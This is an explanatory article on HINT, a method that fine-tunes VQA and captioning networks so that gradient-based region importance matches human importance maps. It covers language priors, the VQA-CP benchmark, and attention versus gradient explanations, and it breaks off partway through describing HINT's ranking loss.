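# HINT: training neural networks to rely on the image regions people mark as important

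## Image question answering, attention and importance maps

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), a way of fine-tuning a neural network that already performs some task on images. HINT trains the network so that the image regions that most affect its output are the ones people consider most important. The training signal comes from human importance maps, which are heat maps showing the parts of an image that a person marked, uncovered or looked at while doing the task. HINT was meant to help the network answer better on unfamiliar data and to make explanations of its answers more accurate, but researchers have since disputed both points. Training on human maps may also pass the annotators' biases into the network.

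HINT's main test bed was visual question answering (VQA). A VQA system takes a photograph and a free-form question about it, such as "What color are the bananas?", and returns a short answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out the task in *VQA* and collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. They asked crowd workers for questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer. Ten other workers then answered each question. A system's answer scores $\min(n/3, 1)$, where $n$ is the number of workers who gave exactly that answer, so "tan" gets two thirds if two people wrote it and full marks if three or more did. Nearly nine in ten answers are a single word, so most systems treat the task as classification. They score a fixed list of common answers and return the one with the highest score.

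### Answering without the image

The workers had instructions to write questions that need the image, but many of their questions can be answered fairly well without it. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured how often a fixed guess is right. "Tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that start with "How many". "Yes" is correct for 87% of those that start with "Do you see a", because the workers could see the picture as they wrote and seldom asked about things that weren't in it. A network that took only the question as input reached 48.2% on the whole dataset, about four fifths of the 60.4% reached by the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, which also used the image.

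A language prior is a tendency to answer from the wording of the question alone because that worked in training. In the notation of *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020), a VQA system should estimate $P(a \mid Q, I)$, the probability of answer $a$ given question $Q$ and image $I$. A system that relies on the prior in effect estimates $P(a \mid Q)$.

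Selvaraju and colleagues use bananas to illustrate how training leads a network to answer from the words of the question instead of the image. The words "color", "banana" and "yellow" are the same tokens every time they occur, but bananas in photographs differ in ripeness, lighting, angle and number, so answering from the image is much harder to learn. The ordinary training loss only compares the network's answer with the correct one. A network that answers "yellow" whenever the question contains "what color" and "banana" gets most banana questions right, and on those questions the loss does not distinguish it from a network that responds to the colour of the fruit. Their answers differ only when the banana is another colour, such as green.

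Recent models mostly avoid that failure. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five open vision-language models (language models joined to an image encoder) on recoloured objects such as a blue strawberry. When asked for the colour of the object in the picture, the models answered correctly at least 86% of the time. They more often made the opposite mistake of giving the pictured colour when asked what colour a strawberry *usually* is, a question they got right only 18 to 56% of the time.

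Current models still rely on other priors. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited pictures so that familiar things had an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen current models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, where people scored 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the edited pictures, the models gave the usual count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the recognisable subject in the picture, rather than the wording, seems to trigger these errors. This isn't strictly a language prior, but it causes the same kind of error.

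Withholding the image is still the simplest way to check whether a model relies on it. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, testing six small open models on questions from 21 benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 40–69% with the image to 5–9% without it. The accuracy without the image is far below the 48.2% from 2016, but the questions and scoring differ, so the gap reflects the question sets more than progress in models.

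### VQAv2 and VQA-CP

Goyal and colleagues tried to fix the data. For each question, they showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQAv2, pairs most questions with two similar images that have different answers, so a system that uses only the question must get at least one of each pair wrong. Systems trained on the old data scored six or seven points lower on the new data. The 2016 winner fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and the question-only network fell from 48.2% to 41.4%.

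VQAv2 only partly fixed the problem. Workers found no suitable second image for 22% of questions. Goyal and colleagues give the example "What color is the banana?", where the search fails because bananas that aren't yellow are too rare. More importantly, the training and test portions of VQAv2 still have similar answer frequencies, so a prior learned from the training portion still helps on the test portion. That makes VQAv2 an in-distribution (ID) test.

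*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), a benchmark that rearranges the images and questions of VQA so that answer frequencies differ between training and test. The researchers pooled the training and validation questions and grouped them by question type (the first few words) and correct answer. For example, "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" form one group, and those with the answer "black" form another. Each whole group then goes to either training or test. The groups are assigned so that the words and answers needed at test time still occur in training, in other combinations. In the second version, the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.7% of the test answers. In the first version, the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in test. VQA-CP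 is therefore an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, and a network that relies on the training prior scores lower on it.

How many points can be seen by training the same system once on each arrangement. The figures are from Agrawal and colleagues, in per cent:

| System | VQAv2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest training answer for the question type | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Question-only network | 43.0 | 16.0 |
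| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (2016 winner) | 59.7 | 36.3 |

Stacked Attention Networks take the image as input and weight its parts, but they still lose 27 points between the two settings, exactly as many as the question-only network. Access to the image adds nine points in either setting, and the rest of their performance seems to come from the prior.

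So a steep drop in score on VQA-CP is good evidence that a network relies on a prior. A high score is weaker evidence of grounding, because networks can improve on this test without using the image any better, as work from 2020 showed. Grounding here means that the answer depends on the image regions relevant to the question.

### The Bottom-Up Top-Down network

HINT tunes the Bottom-Up Top-Down model (UpDn) from *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017). An ensemble of 30 such networks won the 2017 VQA challenge with a score of 70.3%.

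1. An object detector, Faster R-CNN, draws boxes around likely objects. These boxes are the region proposals. The detector turns the content of box $i$ into a feature vector $v_i$ of 2,048 numbers. An image can have up to 100 boxes, though Anderson and colleagues found that taking the top 36 worked almost as well. The boxes overlap and vary in size, so one might hold a single banana and another the whole fruit stall.
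2. A recurrent network processes the question word by word and condenses it into one vector, $q$.
3. A small learned layer combines each $v_i$ with $q$ and outputs one number per box. A softmax function converts these numbers into attention weights $\alpha_i$, which are positive and sum to 1. The network then averages the boxes with those weights: $\hat{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$.
4. The network passes $q$ and $\hat{v}$ through separate layers, multiplies the two results element by element, and computes from the product a score between 0 and 1 for each of 3,129 candidate answers. The candidates are the correct answers that occur more than eight times in the training data.

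This design suits HINT because the image enters the model as a few dozen vectors, one per region. A few dozen numbers can therefore describe how much an answer depends on each region, and one can compare them with a human importance map.

It also lets the model rely on language priors. The model uses the question vector twice, first to set the attention weights and again in the final product. If the image part of that product barely changes between photographs, the question alone determines the answer. In Shrestha and colleagues' runs, UpDn scored 64.4% on VQAv2 and 40.1% on VQA-CP.

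### Attention weights and gradients

An attention weight sets how much of a box goes into the average $\hat{v}$. A weight of 0.8 on the banana box doesn't show that the answer depends on the bananas, because that also depends on how the later layers use $\hat{v}$. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that these layers can produce an answer without using the visual content, even when the weights are on the right boxes.

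Something similar happens in much newer models. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach" with a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. Models sometimes kept the wrong word they had chosen from the text alone. In 64 to 93% of these cases, depending on the model, the model could still confirm that the correct item was in the picture, but it rejected the misleading alternative in only 16 to 30%. Fang and colleagues conclude that more attention to the image cannot by itself prevent reliance on the prior.

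The alternative is to measure how strongly the answer's score responds to a region. Take one number in a box's feature vector and raise it by a tiny amount, say 0.01. If the score for "yellow" rises by 0.002, the gradient of the score with respect to that number is 0.2. Selvaraju and colleagues define the network importance of region $r$ as the sum of these gradients over all the numbers in its feature vector $P^r$:

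$$\alpha^r_{gt} = \sum_i \frac{\partial o_{gt}}{\partial P^r_i}$$

Here $o_{gt}$ is the score of the correct answer (the "ground truth"). The importance $\alpha$ is computed from the gradient through every layer between the box and the score, so it is different from an attention weight, which is written with the same letter. If the final layers discard the image, changing the box barely changes the score, and the box's importance is close to zero whatever its attention weight.

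Gradients can also understate a region's importance. They describe the effect of very small changes, and Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) point out in *Right for the Right Reasons* that they can be uninformatively small when an input is far from the boundary between two answers. A sum of gradients can be small even when the individual terms are large, because positive and negative terms cancel.

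HINT's measure extends Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed for convolutional networks. These networks produce a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. For each map, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of an answer's score with respect to the map's values and uses that average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. The result is a heat map, often just 14 by 14 cells, of the places that support that answer. If a network is asked the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap, the heat map for "red" covers the lower part and the one for "yellow" covers the cap.

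The same paper checked Grad-CAM by covering patches of an image and recording how much the score changed. Across 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the heat maps and these changes was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for an older gradient method called Guided Backpropagation.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Checks like that one test faithfulness, which is whether an explanation agrees with what the model's output depends on. Some authors call this fidelity. Plausibility is agreement between an explanation and what people consider important. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against conflating the two.

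Suppose a network answers "yellow" to every question about the colour of bananas, and a separate component, trained on human maps, highlights the bananas in any picture. The component's heat map is highly plausible because it is exactly what a person would draw. But it is not faithful, because the answer does not depend on the region it marks and would still be "yellow" if a grey patch covered the bananas. Conversely, if a network's answer depends on the fruit stall behind the bananas, a heat map that marks the stall is faithful even though it looks wrong.

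Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that people's opinion of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness. People need the explanation because they do not already know how the model reached its answer. Researchers can instead test faithfulness by erasing the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes, then erasing the lowest-ranked parts and checking whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will pass such tests in every case, and they prefer to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

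### Training on explanations

HINT belongs to a family of methods that put the explanation into the training objective. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the general form:

$$\min_f \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{Pred}}\big(f(X), Y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{Exp}}\big(\xi(f, X, Y), \tilde{E}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary task loss, which is small when the model $f$ gives the right outputs $Y$ for the inputs $X$. The second term is small when the explanation produced by the method $\xi$ (such as attention weights or gradients) agrees with the human annotation $\tilde{E}$. $\lambda$ sets how much this agreement counts relative to correct answers. HINT's version of the second term compares the order in which the network and people rank the regions.

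In an early instance of this approach, Ross and colleagues use annotations that mark the parts of the input that should *not* matter, and their second loss term penalises large gradients there. One of their tests adds a grey square to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training data but is random in the test data. The square is therefore a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task. A small network that scored 96% on the ordinary digits scored 55% on this version, and penalising the gradients in the square let the network overcome the problem.

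The method rests on a premise stated by Ross and colleagues, that constraining explanations should change behaviour *if* the explanations describe the behaviour faithfully. Using attention weights as $\xi$ is risky because training can shrink the second term simply by moving weight onto the banana box, while the final layers still compute "yellow" from the question.

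## 2016–2018: recording where people look and training attention to match

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected the first human importance maps for VQA. Eye tracking is expensive on a large scale, so they showed blurred photographs, each with a question, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers rubbed the mouse over the parts they wanted to see, and each pass made the spot a little sharper. The dataset, VQA-HAT (for "human attention"), records which parts they sharpened. In one photograph, they sharpened the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and the player and the racket when asked "Which game is being played?" ClickMe, an online game, later gathered similar maps for image classification.

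### Three versions of the task

Das and colleagues tried three versions. In the first, workers saw only the blurred image and the question, and typed an answer. They often stopped sharpening the image too early. For example, a worker asked how many players are visible might sharpen two, answer "2" and never find the third.

The second version also gave workers the correct answer and asked them to sharpen as little of the image as possible while still letting someone else answer from the result. A worker who knew the answer was 3 kept searching until they found the third player. The third version added the original sharp photograph, which made the task confusing because workers had to imagine a person who could not see it.

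To compare the versions, a second group of workers answered the questions from the partly sharpened images. They scored 75.2% with the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, while workers who saw the full photograph scored 80.0%. So the second version's maps kept nearly everything a person needs to answer the questions, and Das and colleagues judged that version the best of the three.

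Maps made this way show what a person who already knows the answer would reveal to somebody else, which is not quite the same as where that person would look. Selvaraju and colleagues say the workers deblurred the image until they could answer confidently, which fits the first version better than the second. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) objects that mouse-based maps may not reflect attention during reasoning, and reports eye-tracking data from 20 people answering questions.

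Das and colleagues also acknowledge that if the part of a picture showing a cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", then so is any larger region that contains the cat. The smallest sufficient region is hard to define, because people can usually still answer with a few more pixels blacked out. Telling people to sharpen as little as possible helps, as does paying them per task, which rewards speed, but neither determines where the edge of a map should be.

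VQA-HAT has maps for 58,475 of the 248,349 training questions in the original VQA dataset and for 1,374 of the 121,512 validation questions. About 800 workers made them.

### Agreement between people, networks and a saliency map

To compare two maps, Das and colleagues shrank each to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells by importance and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They collected three human maps for each validation question so they could measure how well people agreed with each other. They then tested the attention weights of two VQA networks and a saliency model by Judd and colleagues, which predicts where people look during three seconds of free viewing, without considering any question.

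| Map compared with the human maps | All maps | Maps away from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | – |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention (question level) | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Fixed blob in the centre of the image | 0.458 | – |
| Judd saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | – |

The saliency model agreed with people nearly twice as well as either VQA network. Most of its lead comes from the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to put the things that people later ask about. Even a fixed blob in the centre beat both networks. Das and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the human maps that correlated positively with that blob. The saliency model's agreement then vanished, while the better VQA network kept a little of its own. They call this promising, though 0.114 is a low figure. (The same centre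 bias becomes a risk when such maps serve as training targets.)

They also noticed that the more accurate of the two networks agreed slightly better with people, but a difference of 0.015 between two networks is weak evidence of a trend.

A ranking doesn't show how concentrated a map is. Das and colleagues wanted this, because one setting in the softmax can sharpen or flatten a map without changing the order of its cells. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) show the drawback in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. They trained four small captioning networks and compared their attention weights with the gaze of 49 people on 200 photographs. Agreement between two people was only about 0.25 to 0.27. Networks that wrote captions with an LSTM, an older recurrent design, reached 81–89% of that level, while those with a Transformer, the design behind current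 language models, reached 47–74%.

By this measure, the LSTM networks' attention is very similar to people's, even though the networks spread it almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 cells, while people's gaze concentrated on roughly 18 to 26. Because the weights are so even, the later layers receive nearly a plain average of the whole image, whichever cell ranks first. Qwen3.5 9B, a far larger pretrained model, agreed with people about as well as the best of the small networks.

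### Training the attention weights directly

The obvious next step was to make the attention weights themselves match human annotations. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, did this for a network that computes fresh attention weights for every word of a caption. For word $t$, let $\alpha_{ti}$ be the network's weight on image location $i$ and $\beta_{ti}$ the weight that a human annotation puts there. Both sets sum to 1, so Liu and colleagues could treat them as probability distributions and add a cross-entropy term to the training loss:

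$$L = \sum_t L_{t,\text{cap}} + \lambda \sum_t L_{t,\text{attn}}, \qquad L_{t,\text{attn}} = -\sum_i \beta_{ti} \log \alpha_{ti}$$

The first term rewards the right words. The second term is smallest when the two distributions are equal, and it is zero for words such as "a" or "is" that don't match any region.

For Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, annotators had already linked each noun phrase to a box in the image. For the larger COCO dataset, Liu and colleagues had only object outlines with class names, so they matched caption words to classes by similarity of meaning. For example, this matched "kitchen" to "spoon", which would have trained the network to attend to a spoon when writing "kitchen", so they switched to uniform attention for words that name a scene.

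Their measure, attention correctness, is the share of attention that falls inside the annotated box. On Flickr30k, it rose from 0.384 without the extra term to 0.433 with it, compared with 0.321 for uniform attention. Caption quality also rose slightly. BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words, went from 20.1 to 21.0 on Flickr30k and from 26.9 to 27.6 on COCO.

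Liu and colleagues also found that captions were better where attention was more correct. They split the Flickr30k test images into thirds by attention correctness, and BLEU-4 was 28.1 in the top third and 25.4 in the bottom third. The gap may partly reflect object size rather than the quality of attention. Uniform attention scores 0.74 on large objects and 0.12 on small ones, so the top third probably contains many pictures of one big object, which may be easier to describe.

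VQA-HAT covers only about a tenth of the VQA dataset, so Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, trained a separate network on it to predict human maps. They then used that network to generate a map for every question in VQAv2. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.668 with the human maps, higher than the 0.623 between two people's maps. This can happen because a network trained on squared error learns something like the average of what people mark, and an average usually agrees with each person better than another individual does.

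Qiao and colleagues then trained a VQA network with an extra loss, the squared difference between its attention map and the generated one. Overall accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 61.55% to 61.66% with one attention map per question, and from 61.84% to 61.99% with two. Accuracy on counting questions rose by about 0.4 points. They conclude that attention supervision helps, but they report only one figure for each setting, and another training run might easily change the result by a tenth of a point.

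The result is weak evidence in either direction for two more reasons. First, VQAv2 is an in-distribution test, so a network that stopped relying on the language prior would gain little accuracy on it. Second, the loss acts on the attention weights only indirectly. In the equations of Qiao and colleagues, the network pools the image features with one set of weights. Extra layers then convert those weights into the map that the loss compares with the human-like one, so these layers can learn part of the match by themselves.

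*VQS* (2017) instead linked the object outlines in COCO to questions and answers. Supervising attention with these links considerably improved a simple network on multiple-choice VQA. Qiao and colleagues doubt that outlines suit every question, since "Is it a sunny day?" has no object to outline.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Qiao and colleagues trained a comparison network on scrambled maps, so their gains could come from merely having an extra loss term rather than from where people looked.

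### A toy model of ignored attention

A very small model shows how attention can match a human map perfectly and leave the answers as they were. Suppose a network must choose between "yellow" and "green" for a picture of bananas, and answers "yellow" whenever this score is positive:

$$s = b + v \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

The number $b$ comes from the question alone. Each region $i$ has one feature, $x_i$, which is +1 if the region is yellow and −1 if it is green. The $\alpha_i$ are the attention weights, and $v$ sets how much the image counts.

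Suppose $b = 2$, $v = 0.01$, and the picture shows green bananas in front of a yellow awning. If the network splits its attention evenly between the two, the image term is zero and $s = 2$. If training then moves all the attention onto the bananas, the score falls to $2 - 0.01 = 1.99$. The attention map is now exactly what a person would draw, but the network still answers "yellow". It would answer "green" only if $v$ were above 2.

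The attention loss contains only the attention weights, so its derivative with respect to $v$ is zero. Only the ordinary task loss can change $v$.

Once the attention weight is on the bananas, the image term carries the right colour, and a larger $v$ would make more answers correct. The task loss can then increase $v$, but the strength of this effect depends on the data. Suppose a share $p$ of the training bananas are yellow, the rest are green, and $b$ already reflects those odds. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the average gradient with respect to $v$ at $v = 0$ has magnitude $2p(1-p)$. That is 0.5 when half the bananas are yellow and 0.095 when 95% are, about a fifth as much. So attention supervision may well help indirectly, but it helps least where the language prior is strongest.

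In a real network, the layers after the attention step correspond to $v$. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied HINT's ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights, it did little to reduce the model's reliance on language priors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) similarly notes that an attention weight in a Transformer multiplies a vector, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing. The paper proposes measuring the length of the product instead.

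More recent models also sometimes attend to the right regions and still answer wrongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Seeing but Not Believing*) used images in which people had marked the evidence for the answer. In several families of vision-language models, the later layers gave more attention to the evidence than to the rest of the image, whether or not the answer was right. Highlighting the regions the model already attended to raised accuracy without further training, which suggests that the models had located the evidence but made too little use of it.

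*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same mismatch in the older open model LLaVA-1.5. In about 15% of 100 sampled failures, attention was concentrated on the relevant object, for instance on a chair when the model answered "No" to "Is there a chair?". About 22% of correct answers came with scattered attention, which is reasonable because most of these questions were about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy.

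However, some evidence suggests that the placement of attention can indicate whether an answer is right. In *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026), the regions relevant to the question took part in 13.1% of the attention links between image patches when the answer was correct and 4.2% when it was wrong. This correlation doesn't show that moving the attention would correct the answer, since a cluttered picture could cause both poor attention and a wrong answer.

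### Penalising gradients instead

In the toy model, the gradient of the score with respect to region $i$ is $v\alpha_i$. A loss on that gradient contains $v$, so it can change how much the image counts as well as where the attention goes. Ross and colleagues had trained on gradients in 2017, with this loss:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd} \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

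The first term is the usual loss for right answers, where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if an annotator marked input feature $d$ (such as a pixel) as irrelevant to example $n$, and 0 otherwise. This term grows whenever a small change in a marked feature would change the predicted probabilities. The third term keeps the network's parameters $\theta_i$ small.

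Ross and colleagues penalise the gradients of irrelevant features because those gradients should be zero, whereas the right size for a relevant feature's gradient isn't known in advance.

In their main experiment, which used images of digits with grey squares, Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant. Test accuracy then rose from 55% to the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

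A smaller experiment shows more directly that the penalty changes the rule a network follows. Ross and colleagues made 5-by-5 images in two classes that could be separated by either of two rules. One rule is based on whether the four corners have the same colour, and the other on whether the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. Ordinary training produced the corner rule every time. When the corners were marked as irrelevant, the network learned the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images (5% of the data), or 50 when every training batch included some of them.

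Both results depend on perfect annotations, which Ross and colleagues had because they planted the features themselves. Mouse strokes over a photograph are a much less certain guide to which regions matter.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show that the penalty also has a weakness because it constrains the gradient only at the training examples. In a two-dimensional example, they trained a network to ignore the vertical coordinate. The boundary between the classes was vertical at each training point, which satisfied the penalty, but it curved in between, so the network still depended on that coordinate. Forcing the whole network to be very smooth fixed this, but smoothing can reduce accuracy. Heo and colleagues instead altered the irrelevant features during training and taught the network to keep giving the right answer. That works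 less well when there are many irrelevant features, and a combination of the two methods did best, with error rates 20–90% below the previous best.

HINT needs the opposite kind of annotation, because VQA-HAT marks the regions that matter. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019) tried this on text in *Saliency Learning*. They marked the words that support a label and penalised the network whenever the summed gradient for one of those words was negative. When the task was to detect whether a sentence mentions an event, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.9%, and the share of marked words with a positive gradient rose from 62% to 99%.

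They then deleted the marked words to see how much the predictions depended on them. The share of events the network detected fell by 41%, compared with 33% for the ordinary network. On a fill-in-the-blank task with names from children's books, the share of marked words with a positive gradient rose from 52% to 98%, but the effect of deleting the words rose only from 60% to 62%. The two measures use different scales, but the gradients seem to have changed far more than the network's dependence on the words.

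## 2019: how HINT works

Ross and colleagues penalised only irrelevant inputs because the right size for a relevant gradient is unknown. HINT avoids this problem by using only the regions' order of importance. If a person marked the bananas more heavily than the awning behind them, the score of the correct answer should respond more to the banana box than to the awning box, though HINT doesn't specify how much more.

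Selvaraju and colleagues begin with a UpDn network that they have already trained on questions and answers in the ordinary way, and then fine-tune it. For an example that comes with a human map, one fine-tuning step goes as follows:

1. Convert the map into one human score per box.
2. Run the network on the image and question, take the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to each box's features, and sum it to get that box's network importance.
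3. Go through all pairs of boxes and collect those that the network and the person put in opposite orders.
4. Add up the differences in network importance over these misranked pairs, and add the ordinary task loss multiplied by a constant, $\lambda$.
5. Adjust the network's weights slightly so that this total falls.

### From a map to box scores

A human importance map is a grid of $h \times w$ cells, where $A_{ij}$ says how strongly the person marked cell $(i,j)$. The network receives boxes, not cells, so HINT compares how heavily the person marked the inside and the outside of each box. For a box $r$ that covers $a_r$ cells:

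$$E_{\text{in}}(r) = \frac{1}{a_r}\sum_{(i,j)\in r} A_{ij}, \qquad E_{\text{out}}(r) = \frac{1}{hw-a_r}\sum_{(i,j)\notin r} A_{ij}, \qquad s_r = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(r)}{E_{\text{in}}(r)+E_{\text{out}}(r)}$$

The score $s_r$ is 0 if the person marked nothing inside the box and 1 if they marked nothing outside it. At 0.5, the inside and the outside have the same average marking per cell. Doubling every value in the map doesn't change the score, so a worker who rubbed harder with the mouse doesn't produce higher scores.

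Because the formula uses averages per cell, a box can't score high just by being big. Suppose a map has 100 cells with a total mass (the sum of their values) of 20, and a box of 20 cells around the bananas has a mass of 12. The averages are $12/20 = 0.6$ inside and $8/80 = 0.1$ outside, so $s = 0.6/0.7 = 0.86$. A box of 10 cells around half the bunch, with mass 6, has the same average inside but leaves more of the marking outside, and scores 0.79. A box of 40 cells that includes part of the fruit stall, with mass 14, scores 0.78. The 20-cell box fits the marked area best and scores highest.

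Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) used the same formula for VQA-HAT in *VisFIS*. Some of their training objectives need each box to be classed as important or not, so they counted a box as important if it scored above 0.55, just above the neutral value.

Selvaraju and colleagues had VQA-HAT maps for 40,554 image-question pairs, which they reported as about 6% of the VQA data. In *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2019) reported 59,457 pairs from the same source, or about 9% of VQA-CP.

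### Object outlines for captions

HINT also works on image captioning. No one had collected human importance maps for captions, so Selvaraju and colleagues used the outlines that annotators had already drawn around 80 categories of everyday objects in COCO. They linked 830 words from COCO captions to these categories by hand. For example, "child", "man" and "woman" are all linked to the category for people. When the correct caption has one of these words, the outline of the matching object is used as the importance map, with 1 for cells inside the outline and 0 elsewhere. To match the VQA setting, they used only 6% of the outlines.

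The ranking loss applies only at the steps where the network should produce one of the 830 words. For a caption about a dog on a bed, the network gets a ranking target at "dog" and another at "bed" but none at "on". At these steps, the score of the correct word replaces the score of the correct answer.

An outline shows where an object is, which isn't always where a person would look to choose the word. To write "woman" rather than "person", someone might look mainly at the face and hair, but the outline marks the shoes just as strongly. With outlines, the box formula also scores a loose box as highly as a tight one, as long as both contain the whole object. Suppose the dog fills 20 of 100 cells. A box that fits it exactly scores 1 because nothing outside is marked, and so does a 40-cell box that contains the whole dog and a lot of bed. A 10-cell box entirely on the dog scores only 0.9.

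### Importance for the correct answer

The importance $\alpha^r$ of box $r$ is a sum of gradients, so raising each of the box's 2,048 numbers by 0.001 raises the correct answer's score by about $0.001\,\alpha^r$.

HINT ranks boxes by signed importance, so a box with an importance of −0.9, which strongly affects the score, ranks below a box with an importance of 0, which doesn't affect it at all. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero in its heat map and multiplies gradients by the feature values. Wu and Mooney, whose sensitivity measure is also a plain sum of gradients, argue for dropping both steps. They keep negative gradients because these are useful evidence against an answer. They don't multiply by the features because that would tie the measure to attributes the object already has, whereas the plain gradient also covers attributes that might appear only in the test data.

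HINT takes the gradient of the correct answer's score, even when the network gives a different answer. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the network answers "no" to "Did he hit the ball?" when the correct answer is "yes". HINT still computes which boxes raise the score of "yes" and compares those with the human map. The human map exists only for the correct answer, and Selvaraju and colleagues add that it is hard to say what the right evidence for a wrong answer would be.

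HINT's loss applies only to the correct answer, so it leaves the wrong answers unconstrained. Wu and Mooney show a network that answers "hot dog" when asked what a man is eating, although he is eating a banana. The box around the banana is already the most influential one for the correct answer, so the loss has little to correct. But "hot dog" relies on the same box and gets a higher score, because hot dogs are far more common in the training data.

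To deal with this, Wu and Mooney take up to five answers that the network scores above the correct one and penalise them for depending on the box that matters most for the correct answer. In one of their examples, the network calls a bathroom a bedroom, and the loss lowers the sink's contribution to "bedroom". Wrong answers that are close in meaning to the right one, such as "cattle" for "cow", are penalised less.

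The gradient for the correct answer may not show why the network gave a different one. When Ying and colleagues tested explanations by hiding boxes, those for the network's actual answer were generally more faithful than those for the correct answer. This is reasonable, since a gradient for "yes" measures what would make "yes" more likely, and only indirectly reflects why the network answered "no". The correct answer may still be the better choice for training. When Ying and colleagues tuned their own method, plain gradients for the correct answer gave the highest accuracy of the three options they compared.

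### Ranks instead of values

Human scores lie between 0 and 1, while network importances have no fixed range. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that values can be compared within each set but not across the two.

The importances can change in size without changing the network's answers. If we divide all the box features by ten and multiply the weights that first receive them by ten, the network gives exactly the same answers, but every importance is ten times as large. A loss that required an importance of 0.86 for the banana box would score the two versions differently, although they behave identically and rank the boxes in the same order.

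One alternative is to compare directions. Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) did this in *Choose Your Neuron* to teach a classifier about a new species from a description alone. They again used gradients to measure how important each neuron was for known species, and learned a linear mapping from descriptions to these importances. For a new species, they predicted the importances from its description, then adjusted the weights of the new output until its gradients matched the prediction. Their loss was one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of importances. The cosine doesn't depend on the overall scale of either list, so the lists don't need to be in the same units.

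Ying and colleagues also chose the cosine for comparing human and network importance, but a perfect cosine requires the scores to match in proportion as well as order. If the banana box has a human score of 0.86 and the awning box 0.50, the awning must have 58% of the bananas' importance to the network, even though the person marked the awning no more heavily than the rest of the picture. HINT only requires the awning to be no more important than the bananas.

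Ranks discard useful information too. A pair of boxes with human scores of 0.51 and 0.50 gives an order that HINT enforces just as firmly as one between 0.86 and 0.17. With 36 boxes there are 630 pairs, and many of them compare two pieces of background. A person who rubbed the mouse over the bananas expressed no view on whether the kerb matters more than the sky, but a stray stroke can put one above the other. (How well maps fit boxes in general became an issue in later work.)

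### The ranking loss and an example

Let $S$ be the set of misranked pairs. In each pair $(r', r)$, the person ranks $r$ higher, but the network ranks $r'$ higher. The loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{(r',r)\in S} \left|\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r}\right|$$

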